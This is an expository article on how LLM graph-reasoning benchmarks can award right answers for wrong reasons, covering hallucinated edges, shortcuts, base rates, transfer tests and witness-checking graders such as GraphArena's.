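Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, tested six reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. One test used 500 eight-node graphs, of which 306 could be coloured with four colours and 194 could not. In most errors, a model called a colourable graph impossible. Where the text of the responses allowed it, the researchers used a program to search for claims about edges that did not exist, then checked its findings by hand. When the problem was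 worded as mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 wrongly answered "impossible" 39 times, and in 33 of those responses it had invented edges that would have made the answer correct. For Grok 3 Mini Beta at its low effort setting, this was true of only 17 of 143 such responses, so that model evidently made errors for other reasons too.

Many responses with invented edges did not end in this error, and Heyman and Zylberberg suggest three possible reasons. The graph may have been uncolourable anyway, it may have remained colourable with the extra edge, or the model may have noticed and corrected its mistake.

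A model can get full marks for a false proof that a graph is uncolourable, as long as the graph is in fact uncolourable. For example, three colours are not enough for the six-node example graph, because A, B, C and D are all joined to one another and need four. A model that said three colours were not enough because C, D, E and F are all joined to one another would give the right answer for a false reason. Heyman and Zylberberg's prompts require only the word "Impossible" for an uncolourable graph, so a scorer has no structure to check.

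If the model invents an edge and the graph remains colourable, the model's colouring may still be valid, because it can satisfy every real edge as well as the invented one. A witness checker would rightly accept that colouring, so only a check of the trace could find that the model had misread the graph.

The choice of graphs affects how many of these mistakes lower a model's score. In the numbered version of the problem, the models generally invented the edge between nodes 6 and 7, the last two in the numbering, more often than any other. Heyman and Zylberberg therefore built a set of colourable graphs that lack this edge and would become uncolourable if it were added. Almost all the models made errors more often on this set than on other colourable graphs with the same range of edge counts. A benchmark without such graphs would have given the models higher scores even if they invented the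 edge just as often.

#### Omissions that make no difference

An omission can be just as harmless to the answer. GraphWiz correctly solved the problem with nodes 0 to 8, giving the path 0–1–7–8 and the weight 12. It wrote that it was listing all the paths from node 0 to node 8, but it listed only five of the nine, so its argument that no shorter path exists is incomplete. The omission didn't affect the answer, because the four missing paths have weights of 20, 21, 22 and 23. One of Chen and colleagues' worked examples has the same gap, listing four paths as "all the paths" when there are six.

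A similar omission appears in the *GUNDAM* paper, where Ouyang and colleagues asked models to carry out two layers of a graph neural network by hand. In the first layer, GPT-3.5 left out one of node 2's three neighbours. That neighbour's pair of numbers was [0,0], so the sum, [1,2], was still correct. GPT-3.5 left out the same neighbour in the second layer, when its pair was no longer [0,0], and the omission contributed to a wrong result.

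### A shortcut that happens to hold

A model can also get the right number without building any structure. It can use a shortcut, which is a rule that often gives the right answer on the test graphs without solving the problem. For maximum flow, one shortcut is to add up the capacities of the edges that leave the source.

A constructed network has a source s, a sink t and two nodes between them, a and b. The capacities are 3 for s→a, 2 for s→b, 2 for a→t, 3 for b→t and 1 for a→b. The shortcut gives 3 + 2 = 5, which is the true maximum flow. Three units flow from s to a, where two continue to t and one goes to b. Two more units flow directly from s to b, and all three units at b continue to t.

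Without the edge a→b, the maximum falls to 4. Two units can go along s→a→t and two along s→b→t, but a third unit at a could go no further. The shortcut still gives 5, because the edges leaving s have not changed. The capacities into t also add up to 5 in both networks, so a model that compared the two sums would still answer 5.

The rule of adding up the capacities out of the source looks reasonable because their total is an upper limit on the flow. It gives the right answer whenever the rest of the network can carry everything the source can send. A benchmark made up mostly of such networks could not distinguish a model that finds flows from one that only adds up these capacities.

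The shortcut is no longer enough if the prompt requires the flow as well as its value. For its answer of 5 on the smaller network, a model might give a flow that sends three units along s→a→t and two along s→b→t. The total would match its answer, but a→t can carry only two units, and a program would detect the error by comparing the flow on each edge with that edge's capacity.

### What each kind of check would find

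*Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) lists mistakes that reasoning models make, including using an algorithm that cannot solve the problem, misremembering the graph, updating a stored value wrongly, leaving out nodes or edges, and misjudging a condition. Any of these can lead to a wrong number, but the number can still come out right in the ways described here, depending on the question and the graph. For instance, an invented edge might leave a set's size unchanged, produce a matching total, cancel an omission, or support a "yes" that was already true.

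The table compares what three kinds of scorer would find in each case. A witness checker tests the structure against the graph, and a step checker tests the written reasoning.

| How the answer comes out right | Number-only scorer | Witness checker | Step checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right size, wrong members: CDEF as the largest clique | Accepts 4 | Rejects the set because CF is missing | Finds the fault if the model claims the edge CF or skips that pair |
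| Matching total: 0–1–3–8 as the shortest path | Accepts 12 | Rejects the path because 3–8 is missing | Finds the fault where the model adds the weight of 3–8 |
| Cancelling errors: CEF listed instead of ABD | Accepts 6 | Rejects CEF, but needs a full count to find that ABD is missing | Finds the false triangle, and the omission if the trace shows the search |
| Unchanged answer: "impossible" because of an invented edge | Accepts the word | Has no structure to check | Finds the invented edge |
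| Unchanged answer: five of nine paths listed | Accepts 12 | Accepts the path, which is optimal | Finds the false claim to have listed all the paths |
| Shortcut: adding up the capacities that leave the source | Accepts 5 with a→b and rejects 5 without it | Has nothing to check unless the model gives a flow | Finds correct arithmetic but an invalid conclusion |

A step checker that only compared each statement about the graph with the edge list would miss the shortcut. The edges leaving the source do have capacities of 3 and 2, and the sum is correct. The mistake is concluding that the whole amount can reach the sink. Step checkers also need the model to write down its steps. Llama3-8b's published response to the clique problem is a list of four names, which a witness checker can reject but which contains no reasoning for a step checker to examine.

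### Why small counts match more often than long sums

The largest clique in a six-node graph with at least one edge has two to six nodes, so two sizes picked at random from that range would match a fifth of the time. Real answers are less evenly spread, which makes a match more likely. Chance matches are also likely for distances that count edges instead of adding weights, since these are small whole numbers in most test graphs.

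Long sums have many more possible values than short ones. In GraphArena's travelling salesman task, a model has to find the shortest round trip through a set of airports, and each route is scored by its total distance. Tang and colleagues give every pair of airports a distance, so a route cannot use a missing edge, but it is still infeasible if it skips an airport or visits one twice. Such a route would pass a number-only scorer only if its total matched the length of the best valid route. On the larger graphs, the best valid route has 10 to 20 legs, each with its own distance.

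As a rough calculation, suppose that the numbers from faulty responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, in whole units. An exact match is most likely when the gold answer is at the centre of the curve, where its probability is about 1/(σ√(2π)), or 0.4/σ. This upper limit is about 40% for clique sizes with a standard deviation of 1, and about 0.04% for route lengths with a standard deviation of 1,000 kilometres. Real errors won't follow a bell curve exactly, but the two limits differ by a factor of a thousand, so the comparison should still hold.

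A lenient scorer removes the advantage of long sums. If the best route is 10,000 kilometres long and the scorer accepts any total within 1% of that, 201 whole-number totals are acceptable, and the limit rises from 0.04% to about 8%.

Replacing one member of a clique with an outsider doesn't change the size of the set, but replacing one stop on a route changes two legs, and the total stays the same only if the two changes cancel. Small weights make that more likely. In the GraphWiz problem, where every weight is between 1 and 8, the nine paths from node 0 to node 8 have only six different totals, because two paths have weight 21, two have 22 and two have 23.

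The random baselines that Ouyang and colleagues took from NLGraph show a similar contrast between types of question. Picking "yes" or "no" at random is right half the time on connectivity and cycle detection, whereas the total weight of a random valid path was right on only 5.54% of shortest-path problems. In those matches the path was also correct, since any valid path with the minimum weight is a shortest path. The low rate still shows that even a model that uses only real edges will seldom reach the correct total by chance.

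## Guessing the number from patterns in the test graphs

The simplest shortcut is to ignore the graph and always give the same answer, without a witness. Suppose 60 of 100 test graphs have a largest clique of three nodes. A program that always answers "three" scores 60%. The base rate of an answer is the share of test problems that have it, so the best constant guess scores the largest base rate.

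Guessing at random can't beat the best constant guess. If a model picks its answers without looking at the graph, its expected score is a weighted average of the base rates, which can't exceed the highest base rate. For example, if 82% of the answers are yes and 18% are no, a model that randomly says yes 82% of the time scores about 0.82² + 0.18², or 70%, compared with 82% for always saying yes.

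In GraphQA's main experiment, the answer to 81.96% of the cycle questions is yes. Fatemi and colleagues tested PaLM 62B with nine ways of writing out the graph and five styles of prompting, 45 combinations in all. Only one combination, with a score of 82.0%, did better than always answering "yes" would. The average over the nine formats was 76.0% for a plain question and 32.3% when the prompt also told the model to think step by step. On edge existence, where the answer is no 53.96% of the time, all 45 combinations did worse than always answering "no" would.

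A good score can also mislead if the base rate isn't reported. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 86.1% on the cycle questions. If its test set had the same base rate, answering yes every time would score only about four points lower. The model would have closed less than a quarter of the gap between that constant guess and a perfect score.

### Cycle questions by type of graph

A score below the base rate doesn't show that a model used the graph, since the model may have guessed badly. Fatemi and colleagues also broke the results down by type of graph, which gives a better idea of what PaLM 62B was doing. For some types, the answer to whether the graph contains a cycle is always the same. A path graph is a single chain of nodes, and a star has one central node joined to all the others, so neither contains a cycle. A complete graph has an edge between every two nodes, so one with five or more nodes always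 contains a cycle.

| Type of graph | Correct answer | Plain question | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Always yes | 91.7% | 69.3% |
| Scale-free (a few nodes have very many edges) | Varies | 90.0% | 66.0% |
| Stochastic block model (nodes fall into groups) | Varies | 86.5% | 65.8% |
| Erdős–Rényi | Varies | 76.3% | 61.2% |
| Barabási–Albert (new nodes favour well-connected ones) | Varies | 72.0% | 58.5% |
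| Star | Always no | 8.1% | 21.3% |
| Path | Always no | 5.9% | 19.7% |

Assuming every response to the plain question was yes or no, the model said yes for 91.7% of the complete graphs and 94.1% of the paths, so its answer barely depended on whether the graph had a cycle. Fatemi and colleagues attribute this to a strong prior that graphs have cycles.

They also report that worked examples raised the score on paths from 5.9% to 19.7% but lowered the score on complete graphs by 22 points. The examples seem to have made the model answer "no" more often without making it better at telling the two cases apart.

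The overall score of 75.2% for the plain question hides nearly all of this, because stars and paths make up only 200 of the 2,300 graphs. Failing on every one of them would lower the score by less than nine points. On edge existence, the model leaned toward answering "no" instead. It scored 60.9% on paths, where most pairs of nodes have no edge, and 19.8% on complete graphs, where every pair has one.

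### Why random graphs have predictable answers

The Erdős–Rényi model G(*n*, *p*) generates a graph with *n* nodes by including each possible edge independently with probability *p*. Nobody can predict a single edge, but properties that depend on many edges vary much less relative to their average, for the same reason that 1,000 coin tosses give close to 500 heads. A graph with 30 nodes has 435 possible edges. If *p* is 0.5, the average number of edges is 217.5 and the standard deviation is about 10.

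Cycles are a simple case. Any graph with at least as many edges as nodes contains one. A graph with 12 nodes, about the average size in GraphQA, has 66 possible edges, so the average number of edges reaches 12 when the edge probability *p* is about 0.18. Fatemi and colleagues drew *p* from the whole range between 0 and 1, so most of their random graphs had enough edges to guarantee a cycle.

The diameter can be even more predictable. In a graph with 30 nodes and *p* = 0.5, as before, two nodes are more than two steps apart only if no edge joins them (probability 1/2) and none of the other 28 nodes is a neighbour of both (probability (3/4)<sup>28</sup>, or about 0.0003). Each graph has 435 pairs of nodes, so on average 0.07 pairs per graph are that far apart. At least 93% of these graphs therefore have diameter 2, and a model could get all of those right by always answering "two".

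#### The size of the largest clique

In the 1970s, David Matula, and also Béla Bollobás and Paul Erdős, proved a theorem about the largest clique in G(*n*, *p*). If *p* is fixed strictly between 0 and 1, then for each *n* there are two consecutive whole numbers such that the largest clique has one of those two sizes, with a probability that tends to one as *n* grows.

The average number of cliques of each size explains this. A graph with *n* nodes has C(*n*, *k*) sets of *k* nodes. Each set is a clique with probability *p*<sup>*k*(*k*−1)/2</sup>, because all of its pairs must share an edge. The average number of cliques of size *k* is therefore C(*n*, *k*)*p*<sup>*k*(*k*−1)/2</sup>. Going from *k* to *k* + 1 multiplies this average by *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(*n* − *k*)/(*k* + 1). Near the size of the largest clique, that factor is very roughly 1/*n*, so in a large graph the average drops from many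 cliques to almost none within a step or two.

The theorem describes what happens as *n* grows without limit, so its result may not hold for a graph with 30 nodes, the most that GraphArena uses for cliques. The averages for that size have to be calculated separately, and with *p* = 0.3 they are as follows.

| Clique size | Sets of that size | Chance that a set is a clique | Average number of cliques |
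|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,060 | 0.027 | 110 |
| 4 | 27,405 | 0.00073 | 20 |
| 5 | 142,506 | 0.0000059 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 593,775 | 0.000000014 | 0.009 |

Fewer than 1% of these graphs have a clique of six nodes, because the average number of such cliques per graph is 0.009. Janson's inequality, a standard result, puts the chance of having no clique of four below 10%. So the largest clique has four or five nodes in at least 89% of the graphs, and always guessing the better of those two numbers scores at least 44%. The true figures are probably higher, because the inequality gives a conservative bound.

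With *p* = 0.5, all 32,768 possible six-node graphs are equally likely, and there are few enough to count exactly. The largest clique has three nodes in 21,837 of them (66.6%), two in 5,788 (17.7%) and four in 4,970 (15.2%). The two most common sizes cover 84% of the graphs, well below the 100% that the theorem gives in the limit, but always answering "three" is still right about two-thirds of the time.

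A benchmark that mixes many values of *n* and *p* has a wider spread of answers, so the best constant guess scores lower. However, a model could guess the most likely clique size from each graph's node and edge counts, and this could score well above any constant guess. To find out how well guessing can score, a designer should therefore test a simple predictor based on those two counts as well as the constant guess.

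### Networks trained to output only the number

Tang and colleagues came close to running such a test when they trained three common types of graph neural network (GIN, GAT and GraphSAGE) to predict the answers to GraphArena problems without producing a path or a set of nodes. The table gives their average accuracy next to that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024 and the most accurate language model in the study. "Easier" refers to the four tasks with fast exact algorithms, and "NP-complete" to the other six.

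| Model | Had to give | Easier, small graphs | Easier, large graphs | NP-complete, small graphs | NP-complete, large graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | A number | 59.9% | 39.6% | 33.8% | 25.8% |
| GAT | A number | 42.3% | 22.5% | 32.3% | 17.9% |
| GraphSAGE | A number | 41.0% | 22.6% | 33.7% | 17.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A witness | 82.2% | 58.7% | 47.8% | 7.2% |

Claude was ahead in the first three columns, but on large NP-complete problems all three networks scored more than twice as high as Claude. Tang and colleagues suggest that the networks might be doing "pattern-based regression", which means estimating the number from general features of the graph. They cite theoretical work showing that networks of this kind cannot count triangles in general. A network that can't reliably count triangles seems unlikely to be finding the largest cliques.

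Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The networks could be marked correct for a lucky guess at the number, whereas Claude had to name a structure that was both feasible and optimal. The networks also trained on about as many problems as the benchmark contains, all from the same generator, so they could learn which answers were common. Claude had one solved example in its prompt. The networks received the graph as data, while Claude had to read it from text that could run to 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

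For these reasons, GIN's 25.8% against 7.2% suggests that a fair share of the answers can be predicted without solving the problems, not that GIN was better at NP-complete problems. It is unclear how many of those answers a constant guess would also have gotten right, because the comparison has no such baseline. Tang and colleagues also say that language models appear closer to true problem-solving. The figures support this less well, since 47.0% of Claude's responses on the large NP-complete problems were hallucinatory.

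A later study of language models, *Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues, 2025), did include a baseline of this kind, which always predicted the mean answer. The study tested G1, a family of models that other researchers had made by training Alibaba's Qwen models on graph problems. The 12 tasks were new, and most asked for a decimal number computed from the eigenvalues of a matrix that represents the graph. The larger G1 model, with 7 billion parameters, had a smaller average error than the baseline on only half of the tasks, and on those its error was still 60% to 90% of the baseline's.

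Herbst and colleagues also read a tenth of that model's answers. The model typically began with a proper derivation, such as computing the degrees, and then fell back on rules of thumb or assumed intermediate values as the calculation became harder. Most of such a response can look like a derivation even though the final answer is a guess.

### NLGraph's chains and cliques

Wang and colleagues tested for a shortcut in NLGraph's connectivity task by building graphs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. They suspected that models might be counting how often the prompt mentioned each node. A node with many edges appears many times in an edge list, and in a random graph it is also more likely to have a path to any other given node. A model could therefore say yes when both nodes in the question appear often and no when they appear rarely, without looking for a path.

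In two special sets of 120 problems each, the task is to decide whether a path joins two nodes. In the chain set, every graph consists of several separate chains, and the two nodes are the ends of one chain. The answer is always yes, although each node has only one edge and so appears only once in the list of edges. In the clique set, every graph consists of several dense clusters, in which each possible edge is present with probability 0.7 or 1.0, and the two nodes are in different clusters. The answer is always no, although both nodes appear many times in the list.

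The table gives the accuracy on both sets and on general connectivity problems. The last column is the simple average of the chain and clique scores. Wang and colleagues used text-davinci-003 as their default model.

| Prompt | General | Chains | Cliques | Average of chains and cliques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 74.67% | 51.67% | 60.83% | 56.3% |
| Solved examples | 83.33% | 45.00% | 73.33% | 59.2% |
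| Solved examples with reasoning | 85.33% | 40.83% | 85.00% | 62.9% |
| Question and an instruction to think step by step | 66.00% | 92.50% | 52.50% | 72.5% |
| Most common of five answers, after examples with reasoning | 82.67% | 44.17% | 83.33% | 63.8% |

Four of the five prompts scored much lower on chains than on general problems, by as much as 44.5 points. The exception was zero-shot chain of thought, which tells the model to think step by step but gives no examples. It scored 66.00% on general problems and 92.50% on chains.

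Because every chain answer is yes, a model can score well on chains by saying yes more often. With the step-by-step instruction, the model said yes to 92.5% of the chains and, assuming it always answered yes or no, to 47.5% of the cliques. This lean towards yes can't be the whole explanation, though, because the model still said yes far more often when yes was correct. Its average over the two sets was the best of the five, even though its score on general problems was the worst.

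Wang and colleagues concluded that the models rely on such spurious patterns. The chain results support this better than the clique results do. A model that went by mentions alone should have failed on both sets, but with solved examples and reasoning, the tested model scored 85.00% on cliques, almost the same as on general problems. Scores on chains may also have fallen because the two ends of a chain can be many steps apart, and a long path gives a model more chances to make a mistake. So it is safer to conclude that the general scores overstated how well the model could find paths, and to leave open how far it was counting mentions.

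A model can also score well on either set by always giving the same answer. Always answering yes scores 100% on chains and 0% on cliques, so either score is hard to interpret without the other.

### How random training graphs can teach a shortcut

Better evidence for the shortcut that Wang and colleagues had in mind comes from much smaller models. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer versions of the transformer, the type of network behind language models. Each model took as input a grid showing which nodes share an edge, and predicted for every pair of nodes whether a path joins them. The training graphs came from G(20, 0.08).

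On new graphs from the same source, the models were almost perfect, even though a graph counted as correct only if the model got every pair right. Ye and colleagues then tested them on graphs made of either two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node cliques. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on both types. Adding layers and searching over training settings did not help.

Long paths don't explain this failure. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can decide connectivity in every graph where connected nodes are at most 3<sup>*L*</sup> steps apart. The first layer joins short connections into connections of up to three steps, the second joins those into connections of up to nine, and so on. Two layers can therefore reach nine steps, the distance between the ends of a ten-node chain.

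Whether the model relies on a shortcut depends on its training graphs. Under certain symmetry assumptions, the weights of the simplified model split into two parts. One combines connections step by step and never treats two nodes as connected unless there is a path between them. The other ignores paths and uses a degree rule, which treats two nodes as connected if both have many edges. Both parts grow early in training because both help with easy pairs. After that, training on disconnected graphs weakens the degree rule, since it predicts connections that aren't there. Training on connected nodes that are too far apart for the step-by-step method strengthens the rule, because only it can get those pairs right. If the training set has enough of these distant pairs, the model comes to depend on the degree rule.

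Ye and colleagues tested this by removing from the training set all graphs with connected nodes more than nine steps apart. A standard two-layer transformer trained on the remaining graphs did generalise to the pairs of chains and also improved on the pairs of cliques. In a smaller experiment, removing too many graphs also hurt, because models that had seen only very short paths did not learn to follow longer ones.

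These results show that random training graphs can teach a network a degree-counting shortcut, and that random test graphs can then fail to reveal it. The networks were small and used no text or written reasoning, so large language models may not use the same rule. Large models have also improved since Wang and colleagues' experiments in 2023. Ye and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that the leading models were almost perfect at connectivity on small graphs.

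### Pairs of graphs that differ by one edge

A more general defence is to use pairs of graphs that look almost the same but have different answers. The two flow networks in the previous section are such a pair, because adding up the capacities at the source gives the right answer for only one of them.

A connectivity benchmark can test whether nodes A and H are connected in two similar graphs. The first is the chain A–B–C–D–E–F–G–H, and the second is the same chain with the edge DE replaced by BD. Both graphs have seven edges, and A and H each have one edge in both, but no path joins A and H in the second graph. A rule based on the number of edges or on the degrees of A and H gives the same answer for both graphs, so it gets one wrong. If the benchmark gives a mark only when both answers are right, always giving the same answer scores zero, and tossing a coin for each answer scores 25% on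 average.

NLGraph's cycle task uses a related method. Wang and colleagues used graphs without cycles for the "no" questions and added random edges to such graphs to make the "yes" questions. This balances the answers, so a constant guess scores only 50%. But a graph without cycles always has fewer edges than nodes, and the "yes" graphs have extra edges, so a model could do better than chance by comparing the two counts. Moving an edge, as in the eight-node example, avoids this problem because the number of edges stays the same.

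### Real and random graphs

Test graphs can also come from real networks, which don't follow the statistics of G(*n*, *p*). Tang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's results on GraphArena's real graphs with its results on Erdős–Rényi graphs of similar size. The common-neighbour task asks for every node that shares an edge with both of two given nodes.

| Task | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, random | Hallucinatory, real | Hallucinatory, random |
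|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours, small graphs | 77.8% | 98.6% | 8.8% | 0.4% |
| Common neighbours, large graphs | 62.6% | 73.0% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Shortest path, small graphs | 90.4% | 94.6% | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Shortest path, large graphs | 68.0% | 70.2% | 22.4% | 14.6% |

GPT-4o was more accurate on random graphs in every case, by 2 to 21 points. Tang and colleagues concluded that testing only on synthetic graphs could lead researchers to overestimate how well a model generalises. That warning seems right, but the cause of the gap is uncertain. Graphs of similar size can differ in their number of edges, and more edges mean a longer text for the model to read.

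The comparison also doesn't measure guessing, because GPT-4o had to give a witness for both kinds of graph. The table shows that real graphs were harder, but it doesn't show whether their answers were less predictable. Real networks have their own regularities, and a benchmark that samples tightly knit groups of co-authors may well have a narrow range of clique sizes. Its designers would need to compute the base rates to find out.

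Newer benchmarks have followed GraphArena in using real networks. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* introduced GrAlgoBench, which uses random walks to sample subgraphs of 8 to 160 nodes from real graphs, according to *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). Larger graphs can make constant guesses less successful on tasks where the range of answers grows with graph size. They have the opposite effect for cliques in random graphs because, by the theorem, the size of the largest clique becomes more predictable as the graph grows.

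### Tests of transfer to new patterns

A model trained on graph problems may have learned how to solve them or only what the training problems had in common. Transfer tests are meant to distinguish the two by changing something between training and testing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced NLGift, a benchmark of 37,000 problems for such tests, in *Can LLM Graph Reasoning Generalize beyond Pattern Memorization?* They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B on 500 problems of one kind and tested them on 500 of another. The four graph tasks were connectivity, shortest path, topological sort and maximum flow.

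Researchers varied the wording of the graph, the range of the numbers on its edges, its structure, and the task itself. They also moved from synthetic graphs to real-world questions, using 1,000 training and 1,000 test problems. The test questions had a hidden graph structure. For example, some required putting the steps of a plan in order.

Zhang and colleagues set two standards for success. The weaker one requires training to produce a statistically significant improvement on the new kind of problem. The stronger one requires that improvement to be at least 80% of what the model would have gained by training on the new kind directly.

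For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4.4% on topological sorts of large graphs before any training. Training on small graphs raised this to 46.6%, and training on large graphs raised it to 75.2%. Training on small graphs therefore produced about 60% of the gain from training on large ones (42.2 of 70.8 points), which is a clear improvement but falls short of the stronger standard. The same model scored 94.2% on small graphs, so testing only on small graphs would have given a much better impression of what it had learned.

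| What changed | Met the weaker standard | Met the stronger standard |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, numbers or structure | 75% of cases | 35% of cases |
| The graph task | 33% | Never |
| From synthetic graphs to real-world questions | 6% | Not given |

In 69% of the real-world cases, training on synthetic graphs made the model worse. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models were mostly repeating patterns. That may be too harsh a reading of the results where the task changed, because learning a sound method for topological sorting wouldn't necessarily improve performance on maximum flow. The drop in performance from small to large graphs is better evidence, because the same method works at both sizes, although longer calculations also allow more mistakes. Both models are now old, and Zhang and colleagues called for tests on stronger ones.

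Herbst and colleagues renumbered the nodes in each graph without changing its structure. The right answer stays the same, except that any nodes named in it take their new numbers. They did this ten times for each of 4,900 problems across 49 tasks. The specialised G1 models lost more accuracy than the Qwen models they came from.

Bipartite matching shows how a loss like this can arise. In the original data, the first of the two groups of nodes always had the lowest numbers, for example 1 to 7, and the second group had the rest. A model could learn to split the list at some point instead of working out the groups from the edges. Once the numbers were random, that rule no longer worked, and performance dropped.

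The order of the edges also mattered. G1 was on average the most sensitive to shuffling the edge list, which leaves the graph unchanged but scatters each node's neighbours across the text. The larger general-purpose models in the study, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, were steadier. gpt-oss-120b averaged 88% accuracy in three of the four text formats that Herbst and colleagues compared. They argue that researchers shouldn't judge progress by accuracy in a single fixed format.

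### Right answers that still have a wrong witness

All these designs change the graphs, and most make a blind guess less likely to be right, but none changes what is scored. If only a word or a number is scored, a model can pass with an invalid witness. On NLGraph's chains, for instance, a path with invented edges still leads to the right answer, "yes". Using real networks doesn't prevent this either, since the false clique that Llama3-8b gave in GraphArena came from a real network of co-authors.

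Even testing a model on two graphs that differ by one edge can fail to reveal the error if both graphs have the same answer. In the six-node example graph, the largest clique is ABCD. If a designer moves the edge AB to join C and F, ABCD is no longer a clique but CDEF becomes one, so the largest clique still has four nodes. A model that misses the change and names ABCD both times gets the number right on both graphs.

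## Checking the structure behind the number

If a model still names ABCD after the edge AB has moved, its number is right, but a program can find the mistake by looking up each pair of nodes in the edge list. GraphArena checks every response this way. Its prompts ask for nodes instead of a number, and a script tests those nodes against the graph before comparing the size or length of the answer with the optimum.

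### GraphArena's procedure

GraphArena has ten tasks, each with 500 small and 500 large graphs. The graphs come from co-authorships in DBLP, a combination of four social networks, air routes in OpenFlights, facts in DBpedia (a structured version of Wikipedia) and molecules in PubChemQC, a chemistry database. To extract a graph from a large network, Tang and colleagues run a random walk that repeatedly returns to its starting node, then keep the nodes it visits most often. The molecules are small enough to use whole.

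Each prompt defines the task, gives a solved example and specifies an answer format, such as a list of authors in square brackets. Scoring then takes three steps.

1. A regular expression, which is a pattern for finding text, looks for the list in the response. If it finds no usable list, the response is missing.
2. A script tests whether the list meets the task's basic requirement. If it doesn't, the response is hallucinatory.
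3. The script computes the score of the list, such as its number of nodes or total distance, and compares it with the optimum from an exact algorithm. If they match, the response is correct, and otherwise it is suboptimal.

For the clique task, a checker of this kind could be written as follows.

```
check_clique(response, graph, optimum):
    S = the bracketed list of names in response
    if there is no such list, or it is empty:
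        return "missing"
    if S repeats a name, or has a name that is not in graph:
        return "hallucinatory"
    for each pair of names u, v in S:
        if graph has no edge between u and v:
            return "hallucinatory"
    if the number of names in S equals optimum:
        return "correct"
    return "suboptimal"
```

On the original six-node graph, where the optimum is 4, this program labels CDEF hallucinatory when it reaches the pair CF. It labels ABC suboptimal and ABCD correct. The test for repeated names matters more in the independent-set task, where no two members may share an edge. Without this test, the list A, F, F could pass as a set of three.

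The other tasks need different tests, but the three steps are the same.

| Task | The model lists | Feasible if | Optimal if it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | Authors | Each shares an edge with both given authors | The most authors |
| Shortest distance | A path | It joins the two given nodes and every step is an edge | The fewest edges |
| Connected components | One node from each component | No two nodes are in the same component | The most nodes |
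| Diameter | A path | No shorter path joins its two ends | The most edges |
| Maximum clique | Authors | Every two share an edge | The most authors |
| Maximum independent set | Users | No two share an edge | The most users |
| Minimum vertex cover | Users | Every edge has at least one end in the list | The fewest users |
| Maximum common subgraph | Atoms from each of two molecules | Both selections have the same pattern of bonds | The most atoms |
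| Graph edit distance | A partner in molecule B for each atom in molecule A | No two atoms have the same partner | The fewest edits needed to turn A into B |
| Travelling salesman | A route | It visits every airport once and returns to the start | The shortest total distance |

GraphArena's component task makes a counting question checkable by changing the format of the answer. Instead of asking "How many components are there?", which has only a number as its answer, it asks for one node from each component. If a graph has three components and the model lists three nodes from different components, the list covers all of them.

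Feasible answers can be easy to give. A single node is a clique, the full set of nodes is always a vertex cover, and any one-to-one pairing of atoms is feasible in the edit-distance task. A model that always gave such answers would never be hallucinatory on these three tasks, so the share of feasible responses means little without the share of correct ones. The recomputed scores help because they also separate good suboptimal answers from poor ones. Tang and colleagues use them to rank the models on each problem, even when none finds the optimum.

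### Why a matching score is enough

If the largest clique in a graph has *k* members, and the checker confirms that a list is a clique with *k* members, then the list is an optimal solution. The same argument works for a minimum, such as the length of a route. It doesn't depend on the number given in the model's response. A response that lists ABCD but gives the clique's size as five is still correct under GraphArena's rules. To test the model's counting as well, a benchmark can compare the number in the response with the recomputed one.

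The argument assumes that the checker uses the same graph as the prompt, that the script applies the rules the prompt describes, and that the stored optimum is right. If the stored optimum for the six-node graph were 3, the checker would accept ABC and mark ABCD as suboptimal, unless it also flagged any feasible witness that beat the stored optimum.

The feasibility test is useful even when nobody knows the optimum. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer the same problem several times and used a checker to pick the best response. On three tasks with large graphs, more attempts led to far fewer hallucinatory responses, but accuracy improved only on simpler tasks such as connected components. Checking helped the model avoid invalid structures, but it could not supply an optimal one if none of the attempts had found it.

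### Proving that no better solution exists

A feasible witness shows that a value is possible, but not that it is the best. To check optimality, the grader also needs either an exact solver or a certificate of optimality, which is evidence that no better value exists.

Computer scientists developed the theory of such evidence to catch errors in ordinary software. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes a bug in LEDA, a library of graph programs. One program tested whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without crossing edges. In 1993 a researcher sent LEDA's developers, Mehlhorn and Näher, a planar drawing of a graph that the program had classified as non-planar. They took some days to find the bug, and concluded that a program should prove its answers in a way that users can easily check.

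A certifying algorithm returns evidence along with each answer. A separate checker, usually much simpler than the algorithm, accepts the answer only if the evidence proves it for that input. The user has to understand why the evidence is a proof, but not how the algorithm found it or why such evidence always exists. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for shortest paths, maximum flows and maximum matchings.

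#### A cut for a flow

In the flow network described earlier, without the edge a→b, a flow of 4 sends two units along s→a→t and two along s→b→t.

The certificate of optimality is a cut, which divides the nodes into a group containing the source and a group containing the sink. Here the first group is s and a, and the second is b and t. Only two edges lead from the first group to the second, s→b and a→t, each with capacity 2. Everything that reaches t has to cross one of these edges, so no flow can exceed 4, and the flow of 4 is optimal. If a model adds up the capacities leaving s and answers 5, its answer exceeds this limit.

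The same division works if the edge a→b is present. That edge has capacity 1 and crosses from the first group to the second, so the limit rises to 5, which is the true maximum. A theorem guarantees that every network has a cut whose capacity equals the maximum flow. The checker only has to add up the capacities and compare the total with the flow, so it doesn't rely on the theorem.

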